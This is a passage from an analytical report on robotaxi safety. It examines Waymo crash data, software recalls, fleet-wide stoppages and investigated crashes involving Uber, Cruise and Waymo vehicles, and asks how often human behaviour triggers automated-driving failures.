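*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis from within NHTSA that included trivial crashes, found the same pattern. Another vehicle had struck the automated car in 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes it examined. Results from supervised tests need more caution. In all 156 crashes with a safety operator aboard and the ADS engaged, another driver ran into the test car. But in 21 further crashes the operator had deliberately taken over beforehand, and in six of those the test car hit the other vehicle. Some of these operators presumably took over because they saw the collision coming, in which case the mistake may have been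 the system's.

### Seventy-eight serious crashes

The IIHS data end in 2024, when Waymo was a much smaller service. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, covers mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. One of the newsletter's writers read Waymo's reports from those months and identified 78 driverless crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

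In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, including an SUV driver who cut one off and then backed into it twice, apparently on purpose. In another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo, for instance by turning left across its path or drifting into its lane. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. One of the 48 rear-end crashes killed a motorcyclist, who ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot and landed in the path of another car.

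Most of these crashes, like the typical accident in Google's early tests, show human error but no failure of the ADS. At 2:53 one morning in June 2026, for example, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV swung across two lanes and hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's narrative, which puts Scottsdale in California.) The SUV would just as easily have hit a human driver waiting at that light. The narrative contains no sign of a fault in the ADS, so testing it among more people would not have revealed one.

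Human drivers cause most serious robotaxi crashes, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what causes most ADS failures. The evidence on failures comes from the few crashes where the Waymo may have done something wrong.

### The freeway stop of October 2025

The clearest mistake in the review happened on a rainy Saturday morning in San Francisco. Waymo had begun testing its cars on freeways but had not yet cleared all of them to drive there. A routing error sent an uncleared car, with a passenger inside, up a ramp onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped at the stop sign at the freeway entrance, drove about 30 metres in the right-hand lane, and then stopped again where the road had no shoulder.

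Two buses and two cars came up the ramp and passed the stopped Waymo on the left. After the Waymo had been stopped for two minutes and 18 seconds, a white SUV also tried to pass it and hit the side of a pickup truck already in the next lane. The pickup lost control, veered right, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital. The Waymo's passenger got out, and the car then drove off along the freeway by itself.

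The SUV's driver, one of five who had to get round the Waymo, misjudged the gap and moved into an occupied lane. But the Waymo had already failed, since a competent human driver who took the wrong ramp would have carried on to the next exit. Nobody on the road triggered that failure, and human behaviour contributed to the collision only afterwards. Waymo could in principle have caught the problem with a software check that cars not cleared for freeways are never routed onto one.

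Waymo's filing contains much less detail. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, on a site that republishes such filings, gives no reason for the stop and lists the car as within its operating domain. Understanding AI reported the routing error. A researcher coding only the filing's narrative would have had to guess why the car stopped.

In the other crash that did not touch a Waymo, someone rear-ended the second vehicle behind the Waymo. In a filing from the same month that fits this description, also on Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo stopped in its lane with its indicator on, waiting to move into a left-turn lane. Two vehicles stopped behind it, and an SUV hit the second. Waymo learned in November that somebody alleged its car had contributed, and without that allegation the crash might never have been recorded.

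### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's latest figures, which run to the end of June 2026, estimate that average human drivers would have had about twenty times as many crashes causing serious injury or death as its cars did over the same distance, and more than five times as many that set off an airbag. The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%.

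The comparison leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair because police data on human drivers also leave out cars that nothing touched. The freeway stop is therefore excluded for both reasons. In answer to a question about unexpected stops, Waymo says its analysis includes the risk they create. That is true when somebody hits the stopped Waymo, but not when somebody hits a third vehicle while going round it.

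Another difficulty, according to Teoh and colleagues, is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in their driverless sample. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain much of the improvement. But none of these figures takes fault into account, so they cannot show which crashes a Waymo caused.

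### Do cautious cars provoke rear-end crashes?

A sceptic could accept all these counts and still argue that robotaxis provoke many of the crashes by hesitating, braking for no reason and stopping where no human driver would.

Sudden braking can plausibly cause rear-end collisions. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 miles an hour and the one in front brakes to a stop. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, she must have been at least 1.5 seconds behind to avoid a collision. If she was only 1.2 seconds behind, she needed about 4 metres more to stop in time. Sudden braking is therefore most dangerous when people follow closely, and there is some evidence that they follow automated cars more closely than others. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites two studies that found this, one using Waymo's published driving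 recordings and the other using an instrumented vehicle.

Rear-end crashes have also long made up a large part of the record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Californian reports from 2014 to 2017 in which most crashes consisted of someone hitting a test car from behind, usually when the test car was stopped or nearly stopped. But a large share is weak evidence that self-driving cars provoke these crashes. In the IIHS sample, two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended the Waymo made up 20% of its crashes, against 11% for human drivers. Waymo's share was nearly double because its other kinds of crash were so much rarer. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and Waymos rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did.

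Both percentages are based on few crashes. Waymo cars struck someone from behind twice and were struck from behind 13 times. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of being struck runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it does not quite rule out that people hit Waymos from behind as often as they hit other cars.

Waymo's larger data set allows a rough check of how often other drivers hit its cars from behind. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. A fleet that never ran into anybody, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would have 50% fewer rear-end crashes than they do. Waymo reports 48% fewer with injuries and 41% fewer with an airbag deployment. Since Waymos rarely run into anyone, it seems that in crashes this serious, other drivers hit them from behind about as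 often as they hit human-driven cars. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by a fifth or more, and pile-ups complicate it. The result is less favourable to Waymo than the 40% reduction, but it gives little support to the idea that robotaxis attract unusually many rear-end crashes.

The fairest comparison would be with taxis, which also stop frequently at the kerb. Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxis or human-driven ride-hailing. Without such data, nobody can tell how much of the rear-end rate comes from how the ADS drives and how much from ride-hailing work itself.

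The individual reports help a little. Half of the 48 rear-end crashes in the newsletter's review happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, and one more happened when a fast car hit a line of stopped vehicles. In the other 23, the Waymo was moving, yielding, or picking up or dropping off a passenger, so its driving could have contributed. Wiacek found that 78% of the driverless cars that others hit from behind were stationary and only 9% were slowing down. This is evidence against the theory that sudden braking causes these crashes, but a car that had stopped sharply one second earlier would also count as stationary. The crash narratives seldom show whether the car braked suddenly. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes an SUV hitting a Waymo that was slowing for a stop sign in Las Vegas in July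 2026, but does not include how hard the Waymo braked.

Researchers have sometimes blamed the car in front for a rear-end crash. Teoh and colleagues considered 53 front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, to be police-reportable. The automated car struck another vehicle in three of these, but it was or may have been the primary contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, the automated car was the one in front.

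Understanding AI also found some candidates. One Waymo stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Another began to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, for reasons Waymo did not explain. Drivers rear-ended both, and also hit a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes for a dog in Phoenix. At least one other Waymo was stopped in a no-stopping zone when someone hit it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the newsletter that one could ask whether the stop was lawful or, instead, "would a taxi stop here?"

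The Waymo may have made a mistake in eight cases, including those four crashes and the freeway stop. The other three began with someone's unexpected behaviour. In Palo Alto, a cyclist running a red light hit a Waymo that had stopped in the crosswalk to yield. A teenager was injured in Scottsdale, and a child in Santa Monica. The first five cases began with a bad route, a dog, a poor place to stop, a possible false detection and an unexplained stop.

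Eight cases are too few for a meaningful percentage, and the judgement in each can be disputed. They do not suggest that strange human behaviour explains most of the system's errors. But in all five cases that began without such behaviour, the harm occurred because a driver reacted badly to what the Waymo had done. A test on an empty road might have revealed the needless stop but not how dangerous it was.

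### What never reaches the record

Crash reports do not cover near misses. In March 2026, a passenger wrote on Reddit that a Waymo in Miami had reached the edge of its permitted area because of construction, braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while several cars swerved round it. The incident closely resembles the San Francisco freeway stop, except that everyone got past, so the order did not require Waymo to report it.

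Traffic violations are missing for the same reason. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but they issued no citation because it had no driver, according to 6abc's *Waymo driverless car pulled over in northern California for making illegal U-turn* (2025). Streetsblog also objects that the IIHS study does not cover robotaxis that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. If such failures are much more common than crashes, the proportion of all failures that people cause could be quite different.

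The companies supply the narratives, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them. Waymo usually redacts only exact dates and road names. Tesla removes almost everything important, including the account of what happened, so readers cannot tell from its reports whether a person or the car was at fault. Smaller operators disclose more but have had few crashes. In one May Mobility crash in Atlanta, the safety operator fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. The hand stopped the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

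The public evidence includes almost nothing about Chinese fleets. Apollo Go, the largest publicly documented one, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. The Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about automated cars crashing.

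## What recalls and service breakdowns show about the car's own faults

Crash narratives seldom explain why an ADS failed, so recalls are more useful here. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to fix it and describe it in a report to NHTSA. If human behaviour is the main source of unexpected failures, most of these descriptions should involve a person's actions.

A recall is largely paperwork for a robotaxi company. Waymo owns all its cars, so none goes back to a dealer, and in five of its recalls it had finished updating the software before it filed. The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and the company filed two more on 19 November. The first six rows of the table come from Waymo's filings, and the last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same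 Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Date | Vehicles | What happened | Fault described | How it came to light | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | Collisions in service | Another vehicle's motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no road edge on the map | Collision in service | Fixed object |
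| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Poor detection of barriers or response to them | Collisions in service, then an NHTSA inquiry | Fixed object |
| Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | A change in how the software predicted others' intentions | Waymo's monitoring, a media report, citations | A person's conduct or intention |
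| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into flood water | Slowed for the water but did not stop | Event in service | Physical environment |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Missed the zone, or put avoiding other hazards first | Events in service | Physical environment |
| Nov 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Events in service | Physical environment |
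| Nov 2026 | 4,488 | A collision where an officer was directing traffic | Poor response to manual directions | Collision in service | A person's conduct or intention |

In all six filings, Waymo left the federal form's space for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported". The faults in the table therefore come from Waymo's descriptions of each defect, which are sometimes vague.

### Poles, gates and chains

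Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a car that hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car had no passengers, and no other road users were involved. The crash required four conditions to coincide. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge around it. The perception software gave it a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided. A pedestrian standing next to the pole might well have kept the car away from it, so a test with people present could have missed the fault.

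The collisions with gates and chains happened between December 2022 and December 2024. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA asked about seven of them in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None injured anyone. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, so there was about one such collision every three million miles. At that rate, by the rule of three, a test fleet would need to drive more than nine million miles to be 95% sure of having one. On a closed course, a tester could hang a chain between two posts and test the car's response in an afternoon.

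Most of these collisions were not strictly unexpected either. The earliest may have revealed something new, but the later ones came from a known fault that Waymo had not finished fixing. Waymo wrote that when NHTSA's inquiry began, it had already identified such barriers as a weakness and was working on software updates. In November 2024, Waymo released the software that it later treated as the remedy.

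### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the car's response rather than its sensors. The filing's chronology starts that day, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April.

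Waymo responded by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA replied that the filing did not include a remedy and required Waymo to amend it. The restriction makes the failure less likely by shrinking the operating domain, but it does not make the car any better at dealing with a flood.

The construction-zone failures came in clusters. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix into planned construction work. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area events had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, but it did not say which explanation applied to which car. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled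 A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that Waymo's cars had been able to use freeways for less than a year. Expanding to freeways had exposed them to situations that they had not met in years of driving on city streets.

Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also increased remote assistance for cars that got into a zone, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but a spokesman for California's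 Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the zones. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

Waymo had presumably tested the June remedy before relying on it, so the tests must have missed something about the closures its cars encountered that autumn. This is some evidence for testing on real roads. The tests may simply have included too few kinds of closure, since crews close lanes in many different ways. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the cars failed because a worker reacted to them.

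### How many recalls involve human behaviour?

Two of the eight recalls clearly involved a person's conduct or intention. One is the school bus recall, which Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The other followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

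Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, takes the problem with officers as a sign that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules. Drivers wave each other ahead and look at faces to judge whether someone has seen them. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, and questions like that are hard to settle by testing with a dummy.

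The towed pickup is harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane while pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. A person had created the odd situation, but the software mispredicted the path of a vehicle that did not follow the one pulling it. Staff with a tow truck could reproduce this on a closed course, particularly since the real driver did not stop even after the first collision.

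Construction zones affect the total most because they account for two recalls. Crews put out the cones, so in one sense people caused those failures too. The share of recalls that involve human behaviour depends heavily on how broadly one counts indirect causes like this.

| What counts as human behaviour | Recalls out of eight |
|---|---|
| A person's conduct or intention | 2 |
| Also the unusual movement of a towed vehicle | 3 |
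| Also construction zones and closed lanes | 5 |
| Also gates, chains and poles that people put up | 7 |

The broadest reading attributes every failure except the flood to people, but it makes the claim that people cause most failures nearly empty, because somebody put almost everything on a road there. A reading that extends only as far as construction zones is more reasonable and attributes five failures, a majority, to people. It does not support testing with people, though, because cones do not react to the car and a tester can set out the same ones on a closed course. The failures show that people must be present only if they depend on behaviour that dummies, scripts and traffic cones cannot reproduce. That requires a reading at least as narrow as the first row, where the count is two. Even in those two failures, the officer is the only person at all likely to have been responding to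 the car.

The fault behind the construction-zone recall might have involved an interaction with other drivers. Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards" that its software prioritised. If they were drivers in the next lane, the cars may have driven between the cones to avoid them, and a test with cones alone would have missed the fault. Adding a second vehicle to the test might be enough to reveal it, but how its driver behaved could also matter.

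The narrow share stays below half under other ways of counting. Counting events instead of recalls makes little difference. The eight recalls cover at least 58 events, and at least 14 of those, or about 24%, belong to the school bus and traffic-officer recalls. The school bus recall accounts for at least 13 events, 12 that brought citations and an earlier one that did not. Of the 20 collisions, 16 were with gates, chains and similar barriers. Treating the two freeway recalls as one persistent fault raises the narrow share to two in seven. Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, issued a recall in 2023 after a crash involving a pedestrian, and adding it to the original eight would make the share three in nine.

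### What recalls miss

With only eight recalls, two in eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 65%, even if the recalls were a random sample of Waymo's faults. They are not a random sample, because a recall often depends on who was paying attention. Waymo recalled the software involved in collisions with gates and chains a year after NHTSA opened its inquiry, and four months after it finished updating the fleet. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* traces NHTSA's school bus investigation to a media report. Waymo issued the recall over the two low-speed collisions with the pickup after discussing them with NHTSA on five dates. None of the eight recalls covers the routing error that left a car stopped on US 101 in October 2025, which had far worse consequences.

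Faults that are easy to describe are probably also more likely to lead to recalls. Hitting chains is a recognisable defect with an obvious remedy. A tendency to misjudge hesitant pedestrians would show up as many slightly different encounters, each of which the company could defend as reasonable. When Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past Fowler at his San Francisco crossing, the company defended its approach, and no recall followed. Recalls may therefore understate how often an ADS fails because of people, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

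The same applies to failures around emergency workers. The Machine Herald (2026), relaying TechCrunch reports, describes a Waymo that drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026, where a first responder had to disengage it. In November, a Waymo on a Californian freeway tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. This was a true interaction, since the police reacted to the car's attempt to pass. By Rivers' account, it happened the day after the three construction-zone entries of 9 November, so it is not among the eleven events in the closed-lane recall.

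Recalls also do not measure harm. The number of vehicles recalled rose tenfold between the first recall and the last because Waymo's fleet grew and each filing covered every car with the affected system. At least seven of the eight recalls involved no reported injuries. Driving at speed through a work zone could kill someone, while bumping into a chain at a car park entrance probably would not, but each counts as one recall. These totals are evidence of what kinds of fault Waymo's cars have, but provide little evidence of which kinds are the most dangerous.

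### When many cars stop together

In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power in San Francisco. Nearly 1,600 Waymos stopped for at least two minutes, and more than 60 had to be moved manually, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Machine Herald. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold.

The power cut is hard to classify. It began as an infrastructure failure, but it also left intersections without working signals, where, as Hogan notes, human drivers nod and wave to settle who goes first. A self-driving car may have difficulty with this for the same reasons it has difficulty with a traffic officer. A test with a few recruited drivers at a dark traffic light could show whether one car can handle the situation, but not what happens when more than a thousand cars have trouble at once.

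A shortage of remote staff could turn a small difficulty into a large one. In an invented example, each of 1,600 cars needs a minute of advice every ten hours. That makes 160 requests an hour, which three people can just about handle. If dark traffic signals make every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 9,600 requests an hour, enough to occupy 160 people. With only three on duty, most cars would wait, and each waiting car might block others. The dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold suggest that Waymo's staff had more calls than they could answer.

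A more sudden breakdown occurred in Wuhan at the beginning of April 2026, when Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, appeared to shut down and its cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result but gives no cause for the shutdown. People near the cars are unlikely to have caused it, because cars in different streets stopped together. A fault in something the cars shared, such as software or a network connection, is much more likely. Human behaviour may still have affected the harm, as it did on US 101.

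A surprising pedestrian usually affects one car, but a fault shared by a whole fleet can stop every car at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 independently has a one in 10,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day, one car gets stuck every ten days on average, and three or more get stuck on the same day only about once in 18 years. If the only fault is instead a shared one that has the same daily chance of occurring but stops every car, the average number of stuck cars per day is the same, but all 1,000 block the streets on the same day, about once in 27 years on average. A tow truck can deal with one stuck car every ten days, but a thousand at once could hold up ambulances and fire engines all over the city, so the harm grows faster than the number of stuck cars.

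The recalls include smaller cases of several cars making the same error. Two Waymos hit the same pickup within minutes, five drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers make mistakes too, but a second driver would have judged the pickup independently of the first. Cars running the same software tend to repeat an error until somebody intervenes, so a company can limit the damage by noticing the first event quickly and restricting the rest of the fleet.

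Shared faults also weaken the evidence from mileage. Waymo learns a great deal about pedestrians from driving 4 million miles a week, because its cars pass so many of them, but very little about power cuts, which affect a whole city at once and may be years apart. For these events, the relevant unit is closer to a year of service in one city. If a company ran in ten cities for a year without a fleet-wide stoppage, it could conclude from the rule of three only that such stoppages happen less than about once every three years in each city, however many miles the cars had covered. To learn more, the company would have to cause the conditions deliberately. It could do this without members of the public nearby, for instance by sending its remote staff thousands of simulated requests or cutting the data connection to cars on a closed site.

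## Investigated incidents in which people did something unexpected

A recall filing describes a fault in a few sentences, while an accident investigation can follow one second by second. That detail can help establish what the person did, what the ADS got wrong, and whether a test without people acting freely could have found the error. In the best-documented crashes, somebody did something surprising, but a test with a dummy could have exposed the software's worst mistake. Real people matter more in failures by the safety operators a test depends on, and in failures that occur when a police officer tries to direct a car.

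### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving a test loop in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her from then on.

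| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
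| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. If it had kept those positions, it would have had several seconds of evidence that she was moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. If a label lasted, the software assigned her a goal typical of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the possible goals for pedestrians.

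The lost seconds turned an easy stop into an emergency. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet from the point where it would hit the pedestrian, and it could have stopped in time by decelerating at about 2.7 metres per second squared. By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have taken more than 8, and Uber had limited the ADS to 7. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the ADS could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

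The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car had been moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing its operators.

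The woman had methamphetamine in her blood. Investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her. If she expected it to brake, she was responding to the car, as the pedestrian does in the crossing game. But the software's errors began when she was two lanes away and did not depend on how she responded to the car.

Uber knew that people crossed the road like this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and they had practised for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. The software, however, could not represent jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal. Uber's cars had also driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, around real people. The operators presumably handled the jaywalkers they met, which may have hidden how badly the ADS would have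 coped alone.

After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated it on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. This tested Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its ADS was driving, and not Uber's software. It did show that a tester could stage the encounter with nobody at risk. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

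Uber needed to watch real operators through long, uneventful shifts, and it already had the cameras to do so. Tests with a dummy would not have revealed what the operator was doing.

### After the car has hit someone

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over towards the side of the road. She survived with serious injuries.

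The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the ADS failed to detect where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Because of these errors, the car kept going when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear under the front of the car would almost certainly have got out to look, although pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane.

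The public evidence comes largely from Cruise's side. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits for reasons that included its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, based his study of the crash on the law firm's report and Exponent's analysis, which is public only in redacted form. Second-hand accounts also call for caution. Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, read five news stories about it and suspected that four of the writers had not read the report.

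A tester would not need to reproduce the human driver's collision with the woman, which would be very hard to do on a test track. By the time the car moved off, the woman was trapped and could make no choices that affected it. A tester could have driven the car into a soft dummy, left the dummy underneath, and waited to see whether the car moved. Repeating this with the dummy in front, at the side and under the middle of the car would have tested whether the ADS correctly identified where it had hit someone. This test would be impossible with a human participant.

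A Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, made the opposite mistake in November 2025, staying still when it clearly should have moved. A teenage passenger opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 miles an hour and got out before it had stopped. The car braked hard, but a wheel rolled onto his right foot at 4 miles an hour and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. The foot was not broken. It is unclear whether the car could have avoided the foot, since the boy had left a moving vehicle. Understanding AI, which pieced the incident together from Waymo's crash report and a statement to the Washington Post, suggested that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of what happened to Cruise.

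Requiring a car always to pull over after hitting someone would repeat the Cruise dragging, while forbidding it to move would repeat the Scottsdale incident. The ADS has to know where the person is in relation to the wheels, or hand the decision to someone who can find out. Eight minutes should be long enough for a remote worker to speak to people at the scene. Testers could put a weighted dummy leg under a wheel and run the whole exercise, including the call to remote staff. Those staff should be real employees who have not been told about the test, because they can make mistakes too. NTSB investigators found that a remote agent gave the wrong answer when a Waymo in Austin sent a query about a stopped school bus.

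### A child between queued cars in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left into 24th Street with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and ran across the road, hidden at first by the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

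NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car, places the collision in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone.

Within days, Waymo defended the car's performance in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company wrote that the car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

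In Waymo's comparison, both drivers approach at the same speed, and the ADS's advantage comes from reacting sooner. As a rough calculation, suppose both brake at 7 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 miles an hour to 6 takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.3. The modelled human therefore began braking 2.3 metres later, a distance the car covers in about 0.3 seconds at 17 miles an hour.

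Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to the assumption that a human driver would approach at the same speed as the robotaxi. Waymo's model measures how a driver responds once a conflict is visible and leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman wants a comparison with a careful and competent driver, who would expect children to appear between cars during a school drop-off. He writes that a child doing so is "not an exotic, unexpected event" but part of an ordinary Friday. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* presents this as a stronger standard than one based on a driver who is always attentive.

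The car had slowed to 6 miles an hour when it hit the girl and needed only another half a metre to stop. If it had been travelling at 16 miles an hour instead of 17 when she appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped just short of her. Assuming a different reaction time or braking rate hardly changes this result. A human driver who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the car would have had to be travelling at 13 or 14 miles an hour to stop in time. The girl had also come from the car's left and almost cleared its front when it hit her, so a slightly slower car might have missed her without stopping.

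So the attentive driver in Waymo's model would have hit her harder than the Waymo did, while a less alert driver who had slowed to 13 because of the school might not have hit her at all. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman compares this to how old drivers have much better safety records than young drivers despite their slower reflexes.

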